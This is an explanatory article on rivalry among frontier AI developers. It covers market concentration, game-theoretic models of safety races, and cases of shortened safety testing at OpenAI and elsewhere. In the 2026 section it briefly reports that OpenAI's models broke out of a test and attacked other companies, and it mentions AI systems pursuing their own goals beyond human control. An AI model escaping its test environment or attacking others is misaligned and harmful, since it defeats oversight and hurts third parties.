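# Competition among frontier AI developers and government-brokered safety norms

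## The few companies at the frontier and the worry about their rivalry

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. At the end of 2026, five American companies fit that description: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, investors, engineers and computing power. Their models can do harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Checking a model for such dangers takes time, and a rival may release its own model first. Researchers, officials and the companies disagree about how much this rivalry makes AI less safe. They also disagree about government-brokered norms, a remedy that several governments have tried. These norms are shared standards of conduct that competitors adopt after a government brings them together, or drafts or endorses the standards.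 Supporters think such norms let companies slow down together when none would do so alone. Critics suspect that the companies are writing their own rules with government approval, or forming a cartel.

### The developers and the distance between them

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells its Claude models mainly to businesses. Google builds Gemini and Meta builds Muse. Elon Musk's xAI, which recent sources call SpaceXAI, builds Grok. The closest competitors outside the United States are Chinese, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Several Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model's numerical parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

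How close these companies are depends on how it is measured. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On the website Arena, users choose between two anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into scores. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists these scores for the last full week of November. The table gives scores for each developer's models.

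| Developer | Artificial Analysis index, 27 October | Arena, overall | Arena, web front-end coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 1507 | 1822 |
| OpenAI | 57 | outside the top ten | 1764 |
| Google | 50 | 1527 | 1769 |
| Meta | at most 50 | 1512 | outside the top ten |
| xAI | at most 50 | outside the top ten | 1639 (Grok 4.7) |
| Moonshot | 46 | 1488 | 1683 |
| Alibaba | at most 50 | 1484 | 1752 |
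| DeepSeek | 32 | outside the top ten | 1659 |

Arena's overall scores are close together. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 39-point gap between Google's best model and Moonshot's means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56 times in 100. But voters choose by taste, and ordinary questions are not hard enough to challenge a strong model. Scores differ more on harder tests. On a set of scientific research tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and the best model with published weights scored 13%.

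Some observers therefore count only two leaders. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thought it would be hard for anyone else to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, those two companies held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index. But by mid-November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had to pass a Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to reach first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

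The ranking by revenue has also changed. Anthropic's sales ran at $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, and *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how it then overtook OpenAI, which had been much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported almost $17 billion and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (iXBT, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. As a rough correction, taking the same proportion, about a sixth, off its third-quarter figure leaves about $14 billion, so the accounting difference probably explains only part of the lead. Press reports about private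 companies need even more caution. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's yearly rate at $50 billion, after earlier reports of about $70 billion.

### What keeps the number small

A newcomer to the frontier first needs backers who will accept losses of billions of dollars. Training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million, and *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. They show that it spent $8.95 billion in six months on computing and infrastructure, both to train models and to run them for customers, which was nearly four times the figure of a year before (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*). OpenAI's adjusted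 operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone.

It also has to order capacity years ahead. Since the end of 2025 Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of computing under contracts of one to 20 years, and it must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the machines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging demand growth by a year could bankrupt the company. A contract also does not guarantee that the capacity will be available. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits, and local opposition to data centres in the United States is growing.

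Chips and skilled people are scarce as well. Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on them between 2028 and 2031. In some deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. Goldstein and Salib mention rumours that Meta offered pay packages of $100 million to lure top engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

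Investment ties with the large cloud companies help a developer over these barriers but make it dependent on companies that also compete with it. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more if certain conditions are met. Anthropic rents computing power from both of them and from Microsoft. All three build or sell competing models, and all three also resell Claude to their own customers. Those resales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the holders of the company's non-voting shares are primarily "strategic business partners", so these investors have money at stake but no votes on ordinary matters.

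Direct rivals also trade with each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. OpenAI similarly relies on Microsoft. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, if the leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* are right.

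### Concentration and competition

A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Competition is weak when those firms have little to fear from one another and can charge more or offer less. A concentrated market can still be competitive. The standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopolist scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. For frontier models, the score would depend heavily on how sales are counted, because the companies treat cloud sales differently and AI models are only one part of what Google and Meta do.

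The companies appear to be competing on price. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, and the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024.

Not everyone expects this to last. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has the makings of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Railways are the classic case, since laying track is expensive but carrying one more passenger costs little. Training a frontier model is likewise expensive, while answering one more question is cheap. They also point to a network effect, in which more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users, until a small early lead becomes too large for rivals to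 close.

According to Goldstein and Salib, Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act now. They argue that delay would let present harms build up and leave regulators facing a consolidated monopolist with strong reason to fight them. Possible tools include utility-style regulation of prices and quality, public money for competitors, a publicly owned alternative, and governance that passes profits to users. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also sees a concentration of power, but judged in 2025 that the Trump administration's antitrust agencies were unlikely to undermine that concentration as a matter of policy.

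Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor writing in the Minnesota Law Review, think the monopoly forecast is wrong. They argue that a natural monopoly depends on the fixed cost relative to the size of the market, and in their example $1 billion of training plus $5 billion of running costs gives access to more than $10 billion of revenue. They also argue that fast followers can catch up for less money. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly as spending on training goes up, so a company that spends far less can build a model that is nearly as good. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 clearly outperformed GPT-4. Some analysts object that this figure leaves out research costs. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's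 published figure does too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method cheaply.

Goldstein and Salib think user data has lost most of its importance. Recent progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever reasoning succeeded. Engineers build those problems with little contribution from users. Google's history supports the point about entry. It invented the design behind modern language models in 2017 and had more money and machines than anyone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Even if a monopoly did emerge, Goldstein and Salib would hesitate to break it up, because the prospect of some extra profit motivates innovation. They advise doing nothing about market power, at least for now.

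Later evidence only partly supports the essay's argument. On the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight entry, a Moonshot model whose weights were still unpublished, was 12 points behind the leader, compared with three on the previous version. Models that anyone could download were 26 points behind. However, the tests had changed. Questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance now make up 60% of the index, which may mean that the followers had never been as close as they looked. Epoch AI, measuring in time, still put open models only about four months behind. The essay also acknowledges that it does not cover vertical integration, the ties between model developers and the suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Anthropic's accounts have since disclosed such ties. The essay's case for strong rivalry between models holds up well, but it leaves open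 whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft could gain power over the developers that depend on them.

### Why rivalry worries people

A competitive market can still fail in other ways. Goldstein and Salib see no monopoly in AI, but they still want governments to regulate it because some of its risks fall on people who neither make nor buy it. Their examples are terrorists and rogue states getting better weapons, and AI systems pursuing their own goals faster than people learn to control them.

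Suppose a company has a new model ready and holds it back for three months of further testing. It alone loses sales, and perhaps investors and staff, because of the delay, while the reduction in risk benefits everyone, including rivals that did not delay. If those rivals release similar models in the meantime, much of the reduction may disappear. Each company can foresee this and conclude that it should test less than it would if the others were sure to wait. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each gains by defecting. When every firm cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so, the result is a race to the bottom. Economists have built formal models of when such races occur.

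Delaying new models looks expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports from the prospectus, so if Anthropic skipped half a year of releases, it would be selling only models that now earn less than a fifth of its revenue. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with competitors that lack similar constraints. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting its caution as expensive, so the warnings are evidence of how the company sees its position but not of how much its safety measures cost.

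Competition can also encourage developers to make their models safer. Business customers want systems they can trust, and Morningstar's analysts list trusted performance among the things that could set a developer apart. But customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves, and they have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to misuse.

### Agreement, collusion and the part a government can play

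Companies that can't risk delaying new models unless their rivals do the same might agree to a joint delay. Such an agreement is easier to negotiate and monitor among five firms than among fifty, but having so few firms also makes collusion easier. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, such as fixing prices or limiting output. A joint delay may look much like limiting output to a customer, which explains the charge that it would be a cartel. The investment ties add to the suspicion, since Anthropic itself warns that its cloud partners can see its pricing and commercial terms.

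An agreement among a few companies also leaves others outside it. If open models trail the frontier by about four months, a joint delay much longer than that would let companies that never signed catch up with the products already on sale.

Without a law, any agreement rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies have no legal duty to make or keep. A norm goes further than a single promise because it is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect from one another, and a company that breaks it loses standing even if it pays no fine. Both depend on verification, a way for others to check that a company is doing what it promised. Without it, a company that keeps its word cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping theirs, and is again tempted to defect. The AI Now Institute doubts that promises survive political change. It points out that OpenAI's chief executive,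 Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

Governments can enter this picture in four roles, and one government may play several at once:

- A convener calls the companies together and gives them an occasion to talk.
- A broker drafts terms or carries proposals between rivals that do not trust one another.
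- An endorser puts its name to a standard, including one that the companies wrote themselves, and so makes it more embarrassing to abandon.
- An enforcer attaches a penalty to breaking the standard, such as a fine or the loss of government contracts.

The first three roles work through information and reputation. An enforcer changes how much money or market access a company stands to lose, which matters most when a rival's release makes breaking a promise tempting.

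No government is neutral in these roles. The AI Now Institute argues that American and British officials let companies lead on safety standards, and that the US government came to see itself as the industry's enabler. Relations between governments and companies can also turn hostile. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued the Pentagon the next month. Two courts reached different results in separate cases, and both sides were still appealing when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

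## How a race can reduce safety: models and a worked example

When a company decides whether to hold back a model for further testing, the result depends partly on whether its rivals release theirs. Game theory is the study of such choices, and economists, political scientists and AI researchers have used it to model AI races since at least 2013. These models can show what makes firms cut safety and what would stop them, but they cannot measure how dangerous the real race is, because most of their numbers are assumptions.

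### Two firms and one choice

In an invented game, two firms each have a new model ready. Each must decide whether to test fully or release fast, without knowing what the other will do. If both test, each earns 50 and the chance of a disaster is 2%. If only one releases fast, it earns 80, its careful rival earns 20, and the chance of a disaster is 8%. If both release fast, each again earns 50, but the chance of a disaster is 15%. A disaster costs each firm 200, whichever firm caused it.

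A firm's expected payoff is its earnings minus the chance of disaster times 200. If both firms are careful, each firm's expected payoff is 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 46. The table gives one firm's payoff in all four cases.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival releases fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests fully | 46 | 4 |
| Firm releases fast | 64 | 20 |

Releasing fast gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, since it gets 64 instead of 46 if the rival is careful and 20 instead of 4 if the rival also releases fast. So both firms release fast. Each gets 20 instead of the 46 it would have had if both had been careful, and the risk of disaster is more than seven times as high. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. It can happen even when neither firm is reckless or badly informed and both would prefer the careful outcome.

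### Three ways to change the outcome

Penalties are the most direct remedy. A firm gains 18 by releasing fast if its rival is careful and 16 if its rival is also fast, so an expected penalty above 18 makes testing the better choice in both cases. If auditors catch only 30% of fast releases, the fine has to exceed 60, because 30% of 60 is 18. Better audits allow smaller fines. If the expected penalty is between 16 and 18, each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival, so one tests and the other releases fast.

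Firms would also behave differently if they had more to lose. Against a careful rival, going fast adds 30 to a firm's earnings and 6 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If a disaster would cost the firm more than 500, the added risk outweighs the added earnings, and the firm tests fully even without a penalty. Liability law can raise a firm's loss by making it pay for harm to others. If only firms that had released fast paid the extra damages, those damages would have to exceed 225, on top of the original 200, but a court would have to establish who had skipped the tests. Liability also has limits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would bankrupt it.

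The third change is to let the firms meet again. Suppose they face the same choice with every new model, and each tests as long as the other always has. After a single breach, both release fast for good. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. A firm that breaks the arrangement earns 64 once and 20 in every later round, instead of 46 each time. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Cooperation holds when

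46 / (1 − δ) ≥ 64 + 20δ / (1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ 18/44, or about 0.41. Lasting relationships can therefore do the work of a fine, provided the firms care enough about the future. A firm that is short of money, or that expects one model to settle the race, has a lower discount factor. Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.64. Even above the threshold, nothing guarantees cooperation, because a firm that expects its rival to release fast every time should do the same.

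### More teams and more enmity

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), any number of teams, n, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

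Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − µ/(en) when teams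 choose less than full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
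| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk rises with enmity, and in every column it is higher for five teams than for two. However, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first against more competitors.

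In most newer models, having more competitors raises the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Past a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation (UChicago Harris, 2026) is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

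The economist Li Gan puts figures on the effect. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It slows down only if another month of delay removes enough danger. With N developers, the reduction it demands is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the pull of the contest. With three developers the total comes to 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% if a common rule bound all of them.

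In Gan's main case, two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three devote 50% and run a 75% risk, and four devote 95% and run an 81% risk. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would devote half their computing power to capability research. The direction of the result is more robust than its size, but if each new developer brings its own extra danger, each may slow down as the field grows. Total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

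Taken alone, these results support encouraging mergers, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. But the models don't account for the power over prices that the remaining firms gain when a merger reduces racing.

### What rivals know about each other

Surprisingly, the safest column in the table above is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and so runs a 90% risk of disaster.

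Knowledge can also make a race safer if rivals discover that their capabilities are far apart. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies states competing over a dangerous military technology. It finds that the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

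Both of these models treat the race as a single event. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models a race that continues over time. The paper followed a public call by Anthropic's chief executive for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may strike that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

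The result depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. So a moderate danger can be worse for safety than a severe one, because it does not frighten firms enough to hold them back. The middle range, between 0.5 and 1, matters most for governments acting as conveners, because the same two firms could either race or pace there, depending on what each expects of the other. A meeting that changes those expectations might succeed without any penalty.

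Firms also have to see what their rivals are doing. Developers run new models internally before they release them. If rivals learn of progress only on release, after a lag L, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. In part of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, could shorten the lag. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing about rivals' progress can instead reduce safety, because the race has no later round in which to punish a firm that cheats.

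### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, so they had an interest in showing that companies could solve the problem themselves. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The right-hand column applies them to the invented game.

| Condition | Meaning | In the invented game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the others to cooperate | A belief, so it has no payoff |
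| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all cooperate | 46 each instead of 20 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | 4 instead of 20 |
| Low advantage | Cheating a cooperative rival gains little | 64 instead of 46 |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if all defect | An expected loss of 30 each from disaster |

Trust alone would not get firms to test in the one-round game, because each firm does better by releasing fast even when the other is certain to test. Trust matters once the game repeats and both outcomes become possible. This is a reason to work on both payoffs and trust, as the strategies in Askell and colleagues do: correcting misconceptions about AI development, sharing research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding firms that keep to standards. They stress that firms can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. They also ask why drug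 companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for them.

UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to caution. Gan finds a similar response but a small benefit. If one of three developers slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to modest restraint by speeding up. Developers would also gain by breaking a shared promise that nobody enforced. Bueno de Mesquita concludes from his model that companies may ask for industry-wide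 rules because the rules would relieve them of pressure, and not only out of public spirit.

Rivals could also trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes enforce itself because each side would lose something by leaving. Gan considers the extreme case, in which all developers publish every capability finding at once. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the common-rule pace. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

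### When regulation helps and when it hurts

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors ask whether a race needs regulating. Their models come from evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies are doing well instead of calculating the best one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) sets out the basic version, in which teams must complete a number of development steps. At each step they either pay for safety precautions or skip them and move faster. A team that skips them risks a disaster, and it may also lose its customers if someone exposes it. *To regulate or not* (2019) extends the race to many teams. According to an overview in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), the aim is to find out when safe or risky behaviour spreads and when each would leave the whole group better off. Regulation can help most when the behaviour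 that spreads is not the one that is better for the group.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a two-company version, gives payoffs that show where that happens. The companies earn 59 each if both always take precautions, and 68 each if neither ever does and both escape disaster. If only one company is unsafe, it earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and its careful rival earns 5.4. A disaster wipes out the earnings of the company that has it.

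| Chance of disaster for a company that never takes precautions | What companies will do | What pays both companies better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both unsafe | Both unsafe |
| 13% to 51% | Both unsafe | Both safe |
| 52% to 92% | Either | Both safe |
| Above 92% | Both safe | Both safe |

A binding rule helps most in the second row. In the third, assuring each company that the other will be careful may be enough. In the fourth, the companies need no rule. In the first, compulsory precautions would make both companies poorer, but the calculation counts only the companies' own earnings. If the disaster also hurt the public, a 10% chance of it could easily justify a rule there too.

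Safety measures can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a technology before they understand its risks. When rivals are avoiding the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may tempt those rivals to use them. The paper calls this risk compensation, and it can cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk.

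In the invented game, suppose each firm would lose 520 in a disaster, so that both test and the chance of disaster is 2%. Researchers then make fast releases safer, lowering the chance of disaster from 8% to 6% with one fast firm and from 15% to 10% with two. Against a careful rival, releasing fast now yields 48.8, while testing yields 39.6. Releasing fast also yields more against a fast rival, so both firms switch, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10% even though each fast release is safer than before.

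How often this would happen is uncertain. In Gan's model, developers required to spend 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5% would do more capability research, but the risk of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay within safe limits can then grow almost as quickly as firms that race. Safety research seems most likely to backfire where firms hold back only because they fear a disaster.

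Stafford and colleagues also question whether a close race is always the most dangerous. A trailing rival avoids the risky technology until it catches up if it is weak or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. But a capable and very hostile rival that is slightly behind will gamble on the technology, and the shared risk falls if that rival catches up. The experiment on falling behind, as its title indicates, also links a losing position to unsafe choices.

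### How well the assumptions hold

Almost all of these models assume that safety work slows development. Askell and colleagues assume more narrowly that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Releasing first must also be valuable enough to make firms skip testing. In the invented game, it is worth an extra 30, and both firms would test if it were worth less than 12. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better than pioneers, since they can copy research and learn from the leader's mistakes, and that a weak first-mover advantage would make a race to the bottom less likely. For frontier AI, the evidence is mixed. Followers have caught up cheaply, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which suggests that developers lose substantial revenue by releasing late.

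The models also tend to assume that customers do not reward safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says the market may give companies some profit motive to be careful, but warns that fierce competition can distort it. Customers can reward only what they can see, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge how safe a complex model is. Exposing teams that skip precautions would help. In the formulas of *To regulate or not*, if two teams compete, the unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast and safety costs are negligible, taking precautions gives the higher payoff in each round once the chance of exposure exceeds one in six. A large prize for finishing first would raise that threshold. Even then, harm to people other than the customer remains a problem, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with a car whose faulty brakes endanger pedestrians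 as well as its buyer.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster hits all firms alike. Suppose instead that the firm that caused the disaster bore the entire loss of 400 in the invented game, and that a careful firm accounts for one percentage point of the risk. The gain from releasing fast against a careful rival would shrink from 18 to 6, so firms would still race, but a much smaller penalty would stop them. In Gan's calculation, if each developer bore all of the danger that its own research adds, it would cut capability research from 50% to about 3% of its computing power, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%.

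Which version is realistic depends on the disaster. An AI model that leaked a customer's data would mostly hurt its developer and might send business to rivals. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, governments would probably restrict the entire industry, including firms that had tested carefully.

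## Release decisions under competition, 2023 to 2026

In the race models, a firm tests less when it expects its rivals to release first. Release decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offer only a rough check on that prediction, because outsiders seldom learn why a company chose a particular date. Sometimes a company or its staff give competition as the reason. More often, reporters infer it when they see a company hurrying while its rivals are also releasing models.

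### Shortened testing at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. The protocol covered catastrophic dangers, such as a model teaching users to build biological weapons. According to the Sun Journal's reprint of the article, three people gave this account anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The tests took one week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of the three as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Windows Central reported that an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the launch had been stressful but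 denied that the company had cut corners.

These sources described pressure from a launch date. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition is a plausible reason for the date, though this is an inference.

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The eight people the newspaper interviewed also described the tests as less thorough and short of resources, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes. Testers had had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the new pace reckless, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker. Automation and years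 of practice could explain some of the reduction in time, but not why the tests had become less thorough. Journalists attributed the cuts to OpenAI's rivalry with Google, Meta and xAI, an explanation OpenAI did not offer.

Emails document a case from 2026. In them, two employees told OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, as Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to the longer version in DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. Some months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked other companies.

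The emails show that a release schedule outweighed a safety warning, but the link between that schedule and OpenAI's rivals is a matter of opinion. Joshua Saxe, a security executive outside the company, thought OpenAI had put beating its competitors ahead of securing its systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, thought the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which he said had very poor security and sloppy training practices, though he added that other developers were not much better. OpenAI replied that it took such reports seriously but needed to move faster on security.

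All three reports concern one company. OpenAI may have hurried more than its rivals, or its staff may simply have talked to reporters more.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. A frontier safety framework such as this one links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer will apply. In the new version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

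OpenAI wrote the role of competition into its own policy. The reasoning behind the clause is that if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help drives away customers and protects few people. But OpenAI itself decides which safeguards count as comparable. If several developers adopted such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules, and each could truthfully say that its own change added little risk.

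In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation can keep players cautious. OpenAI's clause is a weak threat because the company promises to stay safer than the rival whatever happens, and it mainly permits OpenAI to relax its own safeguards in response to a rival.

Anthropic had added a similar condition to its own framework in October 2024, weakening a promise that had made the framework stand out. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and it would then press the US government to regulate.

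### Anthropic's pause pledge

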